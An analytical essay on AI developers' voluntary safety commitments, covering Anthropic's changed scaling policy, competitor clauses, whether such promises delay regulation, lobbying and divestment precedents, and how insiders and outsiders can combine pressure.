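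Critics mostly object to how Anthropic treated the people who had believed it. Mowshowitz writes that the company "broke promises that many people relied upon" when they made important decisions. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader recalled Anthropic employees saying explicitly that outsiders should hold the company to the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company accountable for breaking its promises. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) quotes METR's policy director, Chris Painter, who saw the change as a sign that Anthropic was going into "triage mode" because safety methods were not keeping up with its models.

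Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first, then came to see it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest statement to a promise the company would not keep. But they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without copying the Risk Reports.

The old policy changed Anthropic's conduct where compliance was manageable. Karnofsky believes that without something like it, the company would not have made its models so hard to trick into helping with biological weapons. That took work from many teams, and a public deadline gave them a reason to cooperate. Anthropic withdrew the most demanding part, the promise to pause, before having to carry it out, so nobody knows whether it would have done so.

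The company has since shown some restraint without the promise. It took steps to pause training after the break-ins of summer 2026 and delayed its next pretraining run that November. Someone deciding whether to work for a developer should therefore give more weight to a record of restraint that required sacrifice than to a promise of it, and should expect the developer to reconsider such a promise as the time to keep it approaches.

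### Clauses about competitors

Several developers reserve the right to do less on safety if their competitors are careless. In 2023, Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models did not excuse dangerous models of its own, except in an extreme emergency. It broadened this exception a year later, and other developers wrote their own exceptions.

| Framework | When the developer may do less | What it undertakes to do |
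|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | A reckless actor, such as a rogue state, is about to cause a global catastrophe | Consult governments and publish its reasons if possible |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Another developer reaches a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Press the US government to regulate the risk |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | Nothing specific |
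| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment and keep the added risk small |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | It has no clear lead, and some competitors lack strong safeguards | Explain itself in a Risk Report, which the board and trust must approve if competitors' risks are a major reason to proceed |

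OpenAI's clause is easier to check than Google's because OpenAI has to announce when it uses the clause. But all these clauses make a company's promise depend on what its competitors do. If three companies each promise strong safeguards only while the other two have them, one careless company releases the other two from their promises.

In its latest version, Anthropic also promises to delay development in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If all the competitors with such models have strong precautions, it will delay if necessary to match them. Neither promise seems likely to apply at present, because OpenAI's best model roughly equalled Anthropic's in November 2026 and outside evaluators see too little of OpenAI to supply strong evidence about its safeguards. Anthropic also promises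 to try to match any better safeguard that a competitor adopts at a similar cost, but it doesn't promise to delay a model to do so.

### Checking a live promise

Anthropic currently promises to publish Risk Reports and, in some circumstances, to have outsiders review them. The terms below come from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

1. Is the act specific? Yes. Each report must cover all of Anthropic's public models and its riskiest internal ones, and explain why the benefits justify the risks. Karnofsky concedes that nothing in the policy forces a report to be good, so readers still have to judge its quality.
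2. Is there a date? Yes, every three to six months. Anthropic published the first report in February 2026 and another in August, which is roughly on time. The next is due by the end of February 2027.
3. Is the trigger clear? Only partly. Outside review becomes compulsory when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and METR thought in November that the July models might already have passed the company's early-warning line. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review at any time.
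4. Is there published evidence? Yes, with gaps. Anthropic must disclose that it has removed something and try to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees see the full report and could object if the public version misled people.
5. Can an outsider verify it? Yes, when a review takes place. The reviewers can have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve them. Anthropic also promises a roughly annual outside check on whether it followed its own procedures, but that check doesn't cover whether its models are safe.
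6. Who can change the promise? Anthropic's board can, after consulting the trust, and the company may publish the new version on the day it takes effect. It issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Anyone relying on the promise should save a copy now and compare it with the policy in force when the next report appears.

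## Judging whether voluntary commitments hold off regulation

Voluntary commitments forestall regulation when they make binding rules less likely, later or weaker. A developer can keep every promise it makes and still use those promises to argue that legislators needn't act, so campaigners who win a promise need to consider whether it will make a law harder to get.

A voluntary commitment can forestall a law in several ways. Voters who hear that companies are dealing with a danger may stop demanding legislation. Legislators with other bills to consider can wait to see whether the commitment works. Reformers may disagree over whether to accept it. The companies also write the first standard, and legislators may copy it because it is ready to use and the companies already accept it.

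### When a promise can leave everyone better off

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents an economic model of how companies can forestall regulation. Companies first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. The public then decides whether to organise a costly political campaign. If it does, both sides lobby and the government sets a compulsory standard. Companies that foresee this may cut just enough pollution to make a campaign not worth its cost. This deters campaigners by giving them part of what they want, whereas a company usually deters competitors by making it unprofitable to enter the market.

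The table uses invented numbers to show how this might work. A strict law would be worth 100 to the public, and the campaign for it would cost 30. Companies would spend 60 to obey the law and 20 to fight it. They offer voluntary measures that are worth 75 to the public and cost the companies 45.

| Outcome | Public | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign, then a strict law | 100 − 30 = 70 | −60 − 20 = −80 |
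| Companies keep their promise | 75 | −45 |
| Companies mostly break it, and no law follows | 15 | −10 |

If the companies keep their promise, they and the public both do better than under the law, because neither has to pay for a political fight. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* sets out conditions under which this happens. The public can still campaign if the promise disappoints.

Companies can offer less when a law is unlikely to pass. If the campaign had only an even chance of success, it would be worth 50 − 30 = 20 to the public, and a promise worth 21 would be enough to prevent the campaign. So even campaigners who would settle for a promise should make the threat of a law as credible as they can.

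Data on toxic chemicals support part of the model. Maxwell and colleagues used growth in the membership of conservation groups as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely, and found that this threat led companies to release less of these chemicals. The threat of a law can therefore improve conduct, but the finding doesn't show whether the cuts prevented any laws.

The model suits a chemical plant better than an AI developer. A plant that has installed equipment to cut emissions will probably keep using it, but a developer can rewrite its safety framework in a day. Voters also can't easily tell whether a developer's promise is worth 75 or 15, and waiting to find out is riskier when companies release more capable models every few months.

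*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models how boycotts and the prospect of public regulation affect a company's self-regulation over time. In the model, the option to self-regulate helps activists when no regulator is active, because a boycott can then push the company into reform. When a regulator is active, the option helps the company, which reforms to avoid public rules. Self-regulation saves the government administrative costs but also causes delay.

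### One company's promise and a whole industry's

In experiments reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz told voters, environmental activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programmes and measured their support for government rules. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less likely to seek much stricter rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined.

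Two other experiments, in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, provide some evidence of the opposite effect. When companies announced a change in their practices, public support for a law requiring it could rise, though the effect depended on people's politics. A promise can reassure people that someone has solved a problem, but it can also persuade them that the problem is real and that companies can afford to fix it.

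Thomas Lyon, who helped build the economic model, describes an example of each effect in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003). After a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the American chemical industry created a safety programme called Responsible Care and required every member of its trade association to join. One of the programme's main aims was to prevent tighter regulation.

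DuPont, by contrast, volunteered in 1988 to stop making CFCs, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Governments had already agreed to halve production, and in 1990 they agreed to end it. DuPont's promise had shown them that ending it was affordable. DuPont was also ahead of its competitors in making substitutes, so it gained the most from the stricter rule.

Anthropic's critics on the right think it is trying something similar. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, accuses it of seeking rules that would hurt its competitors, especially those that release open models. But a law that benefits a company can still be good for the public, as the end of CFCs was. There is more reason to suspect an attempt to hold off regulation when a whole industry makes a promise with no law behind it than when a single developer makes one and calls for everyone to be required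 to do the same.

### The Sullivan Principles

The closest precedent is a code of conduct for American companies operating in South Africa under apartheid. Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister and a director of General Motors, published it in March 1977, and 12 large companies signed. They agreed to end segregation in their workplaces, pay equal wages for equal work, train and promote Black employees, and help improve housing, schooling and health care. The consultancy Arthur D. Little graded the signatories each year.

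More than 100 companies eventually signed, and many treated their workers better as a result. But American companies employed only about 1 per cent of South Africa's workforce, and the original code did not challenge the apartheid laws. The code also gave American universities and pension funds an alternative to divestment, because they could keep their shares in companies with good grades.

Sullivan's code played a small part in delaying a sanctions law for a year. In September 1985 Congress was close to passing a sanctions bill when President Reagan issued a milder order, which included fair-employment standards like Sullivan's. Republican leaders in the Senate then shelved the bill. In October 1986 Congress passed tougher sanctions over Reagan's veto. The new law also made a similar employment code compulsory for American companies with more than 25 employees in South Africa.

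In 1985 Sullivan gave South Africa two years to end apartheid. When it had not done so by June 1987, he abandoned the code and called on American companies to leave. Campaigners could likewise announce, when they accept an AI developer's promise, what would make them demand a law instead.

### How AI promises entered the argument

The clearest attempt to replace an AI law with promises failed. In November 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. The Act that negotiators agreed the next month contained binding duties. The EU published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025, which developers can use to show that they comply with those duties. Meta refused to sign the code but must still obey the Act.

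The companies that made the White House commitments of July 2023 said they intended to keep them until regulations on the same subjects came into force. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and Congress had passed no law to replace it.

In California, supporters of regulation used the promises to argue for a law. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, have auditors check them and be able to shut the models down. Wiener said the bill would require large developers to do only what they had already promised. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it covered models according to their size and cost, while smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He did not argue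 that voluntary promises were enough.

OpenAI used voluntary commitments to argue for lighter regulation at least twice in 2025. In March it proposed that developers cooperate voluntarily with the federal government in exchange for relief from state laws. In August it asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September without that general exemption.

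| Law or bill | How promises entered the argument | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2023 | Three governments proposed codes in place of binding rules | Binding rules passed |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Its author said it required what developers had promised | Newsom vetoed it for other stated reasons |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | OpenAI wanted other commitments to count as compliance | Passed without a general exemption |
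| Federal preemption, 2025 | OpenAI offered voluntary cooperation in return for relief from state laws | Congress did not override state laws |

### Whether the promises caused delay

There is good evidence that a developer used voluntary commitments to argue against state rules, but much less evidence that legislators waited because of them. California's law, SB 53, came a year later than it might have and was weaker than the vetoed SB 1047, since it mainly requires companies to disclose information. But the governor gave other reasons for the veto, and developers had lobbied hard against SB 1047, arguing that it would hurt innovation and that Congress should make the rules.

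In other cases, direct opposition is enough to explain why AI rules were blocked or weakened, without any voluntary promise. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. It passed a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then failed in the Senate. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one after Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

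For now, however, the lack of documented delay is only weak evidence that none occurred, because a promise can keep a bill from being drafted and legislators rarely announce that a company has reassured them. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiments of Malhotra and colleagues with AI promises. Researchers could do so by telling half of a group of voters or state legislators about developers' safety frameworks, then asking the whole group whether the law should require independent tests.

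Voluntary commitments have probably affected the content of laws more than their timing. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which the leading companies already did. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law, so a practice that companies had adopted voluntarily became the standard in two states.

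### Promises as first drafts of laws

Voluntary commitments may have helped regulation rather than delayed it, because companies tested ideas that legislators then made compulsory. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, which the company could once ignore without penalty. A developer that has followed a safety practice for two years also finds it harder to argue that the practice is impossible.

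Later laws have gone further. Illinois copied the disclosure rules in 2026 and added compulsory outside audits. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the bill, while trade groups opposed it. The article also argues that by blocking federal rules, opponents of regulation gave states time to raise the standard a federal law would have to meet.

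*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) found that a federal draft took some of its disclosure rules almost word for word from SB 53. The draft would also have let a federal agency license auditors and set minimum standards for safety frameworks. Bullock thinks Illinois' audits need this kind of support. Under the Illinois law, developers choose and pay their auditors, who may therefore compete to be the least demanding.

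This development took about three years, from Anthropic's first framework in September 2023 to the Illinois law in 2026. It might have gone faster if legislators had started with audits, but they would have had less experience to draw on. Amodei defends the slower sequence in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026. He writes that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have missed the most important dangers. He now thinks disclosure is not enough and wants rules like those for aircraft, with compulsory tests and government power to block a dangerous release.

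Making a promise enforceable can also lead companies to promise less. Bullock notes that xAI meets California's requirements with a framework that describes its precautions only briefly. According to Nathan Calvin's criticisms in Mowshowitz, the separate framework Anthropic wrote for the law contains no binding rules on the company's internal use of models. A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises therefore also needs to specify what they must promise.

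### The fight over federal preemption

Federal preemption means that a US federal law or order stops states from making or enforcing their own rules on a subject. It could make a weak standard the strictest one allowed. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to ban state AI regulation for ten years without putting any federal safety rules in place. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that Amodei argued against the ban and asked for a national disclosure standard, pointing out that developers were publishing safety policies that no federal law required. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill.

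That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. A president can't cancel state laws by order, so the White House also asked Congress for a light national standard.

In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan circulated the draft that Bullock examined. It offered stronger federal oversight but would have blocked, for three years, state laws specifically regulating AI development. Bullock considered it the best federal framework yet proposed but thought Congress should not pass it, because it would have blocked too many state laws in return. He would have accepted a narrower version in which federal rules replaced only the state rules on the same subjects.

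They introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would have barred states from adding new duties for developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan announced that she would change this to "floor preemption", which leaves stricter state laws in force and overrides only weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

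Companies have a reasonable case for a single standard, since 50 sets of state definitions and deadlines would be expensive to follow, particularly for small firms. But their estimates of the benefit deserve caution. The trade group CCIA claims that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which assumes that preemption would speed up AI adoption. The frontier bills cover only the largest developers, so the cost to small firms is a weak argument against them.

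Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, which makes a federal law that protects stricter state rules more likely. But they will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, fewer than the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Trump, who prefers voluntary measures, could therefore still block a bill.

### What Anthropic asked legislators to do

On 30 November 2026 Amodei called for five binding federal rules, including compulsory testing and a power for the government to block training or use when safeguards fall behind a model's abilities. Mowshowitz reports that he wrote that federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits over harm. He also welcomed voluntary agreements but argued that one company backing out could endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει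 όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

The MisAnthropic statement's organisers, however, say the company worked to weaken state bills, and the company's own letters, statements and draft bill partly support that claim.

| Date | What Anthropic said or proposed |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Asked California to narrow its power to act before harm occurs and to drop a proposed oversight agency |
| August 2024 | Told Newsom that the amended SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs |
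| June 2025 | Co-founder Jack Clark criticised New York's RAISE Act as too broad and unclear |
| September 2025 | Endorsed SB 53 |
| June 2026 | Asked Congress not to block state laws unless it passed a rigorous federal one |
| October 2026 | Circulated a federal bill that would override some state rules |
| November 2026 | Called for a federal minimum that most state laws could exceed |

The charge is accurate for SB 1047. Legislators largely made the two changes Anthropic had asked for, and Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) says the company supported the bill because of revisions it had helped influence. Anthropic never formally endorsed the bill, but its letter was more favourable than those from OpenAI, Google and Meta, which opposed the bill.

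Public evidence shows that Anthropic criticized the RAISE Act, but not how much its criticism influenced the bill. Clark suggested that large fines could threaten smaller companies, although the bill covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on training. Amodei wrote in a June 2026 essay that Anthropic helped pass the Act, but he did not mention the company's objections to the earlier, stricter version.

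The charge does not fit SB 53 or the Illinois law, both of which Anthropic backed. According to WIRED, Anthropic has since argued that disclosure and self-reporting are no longer enough and urged states to adopt tougher rules. Its June position, described in HotNews' *Anthropic invocă „riscurile catastrofale” ale inteligenței artificiale*, also left room for a strong enough federal law to preempt state laws.

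The October draft was much weaker than that position suggested. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the draft would have overridden state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The government could have blocked a model only if it posed an imminent risk, from certain causes, of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. To block it, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could have suspended the model. Evaluators could have certified themselves and been paid by the developers they checked.

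Safety advocates disagreed about how bad the draft was. Calvin was "viscerally angry". Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Bullock, who called the draft fairly reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways. Bullock also saw a possible reason to limit the government's emergency powers, since a president who disliked a particular company could abuse them. Anthropic had reason to fear this after the government excluded it from defence work and made it withdraw two models. But a bill could guard against abuse by having courts quickly review emergency orders, without making the orders so hard to obtain.

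Scott Wiener, who had praised Anthropic when it endorsed SB 53, also said the draft did not protect the public well enough, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026). David Sacks, by contrast, complained that the draft would cover too many companies.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted and promised to revise its wording on state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that a draft sets the starting point for negotiations, so a company that wants strong rules shouldn't open with weak ones. Amodei's November essay is much closer to what the critics wanted, and their complaints probably contributed to that. A revised bill would show whether Anthropic's lobbyists are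 now asking for what Amodei advocates in public.

### Lobbying and campaign money

In 2025 Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each. These totals cover every subject the companies lobbied on, including social media in Meta's case. They also don't show whether a company wanted a bill to be stronger or weaker.

Election spending has clearer aims. Leading the Future, a political fund that supports light national rules in place of state laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its early backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own groups for state elections. On the other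 side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

Musk spent far more, giving Republicans almost $500 million for the 2026 midterm elections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Elon abandons Trump, but AI marches on* (2026). Not all of this can be counted as spending against AI rules, because Musk has many other political interests and supported SB 1047 in 2024. But xAI sued to stop Colorado's law.

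Trade groups also let companies oppose bills without using their own names. CCIA, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, but he signed it. The Consumer Technology Association and Chamber for Progress lobbied against SB 53, according to *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53*. Employees who want to know their company's position on a bill should ask which trade groups it funds and what those groups have told legislators.

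The spending has not so far produced a federal ban on state laws. Opponents of state regulation lost in the Senate, Illinois and Connecticut. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice in the midterms. The spending may still have weakened bills or discouraged legislators from proposing them.

### The September pledges and the White House accord

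Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, suggested in The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* that Amodei's September proposals might be an attempt to head off regulation as public pressure grew. She welcomed slower development but objected to letting companies help run the body that would set their standards. The Los Angeles Times reports that Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, wrote in response to Amodei's essay that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules under an exemption from competition law.

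Amodei's essay asked for government regulation as well as voluntary action, so it is harder to accuse him of trying to hold off regulation. Altman also welcomed federal standards. But both acted before legislators did, which gave them influence over what a law might require, whether they meant to prevent one or prepare for it.

The White House accord of 29 September better fits the theory that voluntary commitments forestall regulation. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to internal controls, outside audits and oversight by their boards. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. All the leading American developers signed, and in experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, industry-wide promises reduced support for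 regulation the most. Lyon warns that if companies expect a mild voluntary programme whenever a bill fails, they have more reason to fight the bill.

The accord says that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Trump had rejected new rules before anyone signed the accord, so it probably did not change his position, but it gives him an alternative to offer when Congress asks for a law.

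Congress has not visibly lost interest since then. Trahan's November changes would strengthen the FRONTIER Act by expanding incident reports and requiring audits of self-improving AI. The elections also shifted power towards Democrats, so it is impossible to tell whether legislators would have moved faster without the pledges.

A dispute in Massachusetts is a more direct test. Legislators there have proposed requiring large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic disagrees with Google and OpenAI over the proposal. The leaders of Google and OpenAI have signed an accord that calls for independent evaluation. The two companies may have good objections to the bill's details or to a separate state rule, but if they oppose every law that requires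 independent evaluation, they are using the promise to keep control over who evaluates them and when.

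## Combining inside and outside pressure

Insiders and outsiders have often needed each other to change what a developer does. Microsoft's staff petitioned without success until the Guardian used leaked documents to show that a customer was breaking the company's own rules. OpenAI's former employees knew about the exit agreements that silenced them, but the company backed down only after a journalist published the documents.

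### How each side helps or hinders the other

Outside pressure can also make an insider's modest proposal attractive to executives. Suppose a safety manager asks for an extra test that would cost $5 million. Without outside pressure, executives may refuse. If campaigners are demanding a six-month halt and legislators have begun to listen, the test looks like a cheap way to show good faith. The manager doesn't have to agree with the campaigners or even talk to them. But executives may then treat the test as a reason to do nothing more, so campaigners should decide beforehand whether they would settle for it.

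An insider can also threaten to leave. But once the company has refused to change, an employee who resigns usually loses a salary and achieves nothing, so managers may expect the employee to back down. The threat becomes credible when backing down would be worse for the employee than leaving. This can happen when the employee has made the threat in public, has carried out similar threats before, or has another job waiting, as OpenAI's staff did at Microsoft in November 2023.

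Engagement can weaken a boycott by making the company look respectable. The developer can point to the well-known safety researchers it has hired and the evaluators in its offices. Insiders can limit this by publishing their criticisms, as METR does, and by refusing to let the company use their names in its publicity. Withdrawal can also weaken engagement because, as Hirschman warned, it removes people who would have argued from inside. After about half of OpenAI's long-term safety staff left in 2024, outside campaigners had fewer allies there.

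### What radicals do for moderates

The radical flank effect is the effect of a movement's more extreme wing on the success of its moderate wing. Radicals may make moderates look reasonable by contrast, or discredit everyone who shares their cause.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments that tested this with 2,772 people. Each participant read about one campaign group with either a moderate or a radical aim and either peaceful or radical tactics, then about a moderate group whose description never changed. In the animal rights experiment, the radical tactics included blocking traffic and dousing delivery trucks with blood. In the climate experiment, they included damaging fossil-fuel companies' property and throwing stones at employees' cars.

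| Response to the moderate group | First group peaceful | First group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Animal rights: support, out of 7 | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Climate: support, out of 100 | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Climate: willingness to act for it, out of 100 | 48.9 | 53.1 |

The moderates' gains were small, and the radicals lost support. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics cut support for the group using them from 3.94 to 2.99, a loss about four times as large as the moderates' gain. Radical aims had no detectable effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. If the same holds for AI, a peaceful group that wants a permanent ban won't make a request for better testing look more reasonable. A group that attacks company property might, but a gain of four points in a hundred is a poor reason for violence.

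Simpson and colleagues point out that their design made participants more likely to contrast the two groups, because they read about them in quick succession. Nobody tried to persuade participants that the groups were the same, as a developer's lobbyists might. The climate experiment also found slight evidence of guilt by association. Radical tactics made participants think that other people supported the moderates more, and once the researchers controlled for this, the remaining effect on participants' own support was negative.

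Other experiments had mixed results. In *The Radical Flank*, participants read an invented newspaper article about a peaceful movement, a violent one or a mixture of the two. A radical wing raised support for the moderates among 485 people who read about protests over a British university's catering, but among 455 who read about an American campaign against fracking, it instead lowered support for the radicals. Moderates may do better if they keep their distance. *They're going too far*, an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, found that moderate climate activists gained public support by actively dissociating themselves from radicals.

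These studies measured opinions after a few minutes' reading. Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman studied a slower effect, the fossil-fuel divestment campaign's influence on American debate. The writer Bill McKibben and his organisation 350.org were urging universities and other institutions to sell their shares in fossil-fuel companies. According to Vox (2017), the researchers collected newspaper stories about climate change from 2011 to 2015 and used software to track the rise in mentions of McKibben, 350.org and divestment, then examined what happened to other ideas.

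Milder economic ideas that few journalists had covered became mainstream as Bill McKibben's idea of fossil fuel divestment got attention, Hoffman says in University of Michigan News' *A seemingly symbolic action shifted the climate change debate*. One was "stranded assets", the coal, oil and gas reserves that would lose their value if governments limited emissions. The Conversation's *How Bill McKibben's radical idea of fossil fuel divestment transformed the climate debate* adds that the campaign did this even though its goal was largely unachievable. More radical messages, such as blaming capitalism, had less influence.

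The newspaper study can't rule out other causes, since negotiations for the 2015 Paris Agreement would have increased coverage of climate policy anyway. But it suggests that a radical demand made by lawful means can draw attention to milder ideas over several years, even if it doesn't make a moderate group more popular in a single sitting. Neither kind of research measured whether a company changed its conduct.

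### The Church of England and the oil companies

The Church of England first engaged with oil companies, then withdrew its money when engagement failed. Three bodies invest the Church's money: the Church Commissioners, who manage an endowment of about £10 billion, the Pensions Board, and the fund manager CCLA. They had discussed climate change with companies since 2008 and helped found the Transition Pathway Initiative, which independently grades companies' climate plans.

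In July 2018 the investors asked the General Synod, the Church of England's governing assembly, to support a plan to start divesting in 2020 from companies that were "not taking seriously their responsibilities". The plan was vague and had no final date. The diocese of Oxford wanted the investors to divest by 2020 from any fossil-fuel company not clearly on course to align with the Paris Agreement. It argued in the Church's *Intensifying Engagement and Disinvestment in Fossil Fuel Companies* (2018) that this would give the investors more authority with the companies.

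Giles Goddard, a priest, proposed 2023 instead of 2020. Church Times reported that Bishop David Walker, who was defending the investors' motion, welcomed 2023 and firmly rejected 2020. The Synod passed the amended motion by 347 votes to 4. Oxford's harsher proposal may have made Goddard's easier to accept, though Walker might have welcomed 2023 anyway.

The investors raised their requirements in stages and carried out their threats. By the end of 2022 they had sold all their holdings in 49 companies, according to the Church of England National Investing Bodies' *Approach to Climate Change* (2023). They also won promises from Shell, which agreed in December 2018 to set short-term carbon targets and link them to executives' pay, according to Axios' *Shell agrees to set near-term carbon targets* (2018). The Pensions Board and the Dutch fund manager Robeco had led the talks for a group of 310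 investors with more than $32 trillion, the BBC's *Royal Dutch Shell ties executive pay to carbon reduction* reported. In 2021 Shell promised to reach net-zero emissions by 2050.

No fossil-fuel company passed the final test in 2023. Six of the 11 oil and gas companies assessed had targets for 2050 that matched the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C. Only two had targets for 2035 that matched even 2°C, and none did for 2025. The companies' long-term targets were thus stronger than their near-term ones, which their current managers were more likely to be in charge of meeting. The investors had also made the test harder by replacing the Synod's "well below 2°C" with 1.5°C.

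The same investors did better with electricity companies. Of the 23 they assessed, 22 had long-term targets that matched the Paris Agreement. The investors asked less of these companies, since they checked only the long-term targets. But electricity companies could also replace coal with wind and still sell electricity, while oil companies had to shrink their main business. Investors in AI developers should likewise expect more success asking for testing than asking developers to stop building stronger models.

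By 2023 BP and Shell were retreating from earlier commitments. At Shell's annual meeting that May, the Pensions Board voted against the directors and for drastic emissions cuts, but neither position won 20 per cent of the vote. In June the Church's investors announced they would sell their remaining oil and gas holdings. "Ultimately we have failed," Bishop Graham Usher said, according to Church Times' *‘We tried, but we failed’* (2023).

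The Church of England Pensions Board (2023) disclosed that it had most recently held £1.35 million of Shell's shares and debt, when Shell was worth well over £100 billion. The Board had been influential because much larger investors backed it, and Shell lost almost nothing when the Board divested without them.

The companies kept retreating on climate after the sale. In March 2024 Shell abandoned its 2035 emissions target and weakened its 2030 one (Gabbatiss, 2024, *Shell abandons 2035 emissions target and weakens 2030 goal*). BP announced a return to oil and gas in February 2025. LBC's *Investors challenge Shell over plans for long-term decline in fossil fuel demand* reports that support for climate resolutions at Shell fell from a peak of 30.5 per cent in 2021 to 12.7 per cent in 2026. The Church's sale was too small to have caused this, and profits are a more likely reason. The BBC's *BP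 shuns renewables in return to oil and gas* reports that BP, which had set some of the industry's most ambitious climate targets, earned its shareholders 36 per cent in five years, while ExxonMobil earned its shareholders 160 per cent.

Engagement did produce one lasting result, a requirement that BP publish climate information. Shareholders imposed it through resolutions in 2015 and 2019, with support from coalitions that the Church's investors had helped to start. Both resolutions won nearly 100 per cent of the vote, according to Reuters' *ISS recommends vote against BP board's move to scrap some climate reporting* (2026). BP's board tried to cancel them in April 2026 but won only about 47 per cent of the vote, short of the 75 per cent it needed, according to Boursorama's *Stratégie climat*. Wilson (2026), in *BP’s AGM votes*, attributes much of the anger at that meeting to BP's unexplained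 refusal to allow a vote on another proposal.

BP's managers could drop a climate target themselves, but they needed shareholders' approval to drop these rules. By then the Church's investors had no votes. Their few shares would not have changed the result, but BP would have won if investors with slightly more than half of the opposing votes had sold to people who backed the board.

### Setting a condition

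Someone with a tie to a developer can combine engagement and withdrawal in five steps:

1. Name one act that outsiders will be able to see.
2. Set a date for it.
3. Say what you will do if the company doesn't act, and choose something you are willing to do.
4. Arrange for others to do the same.
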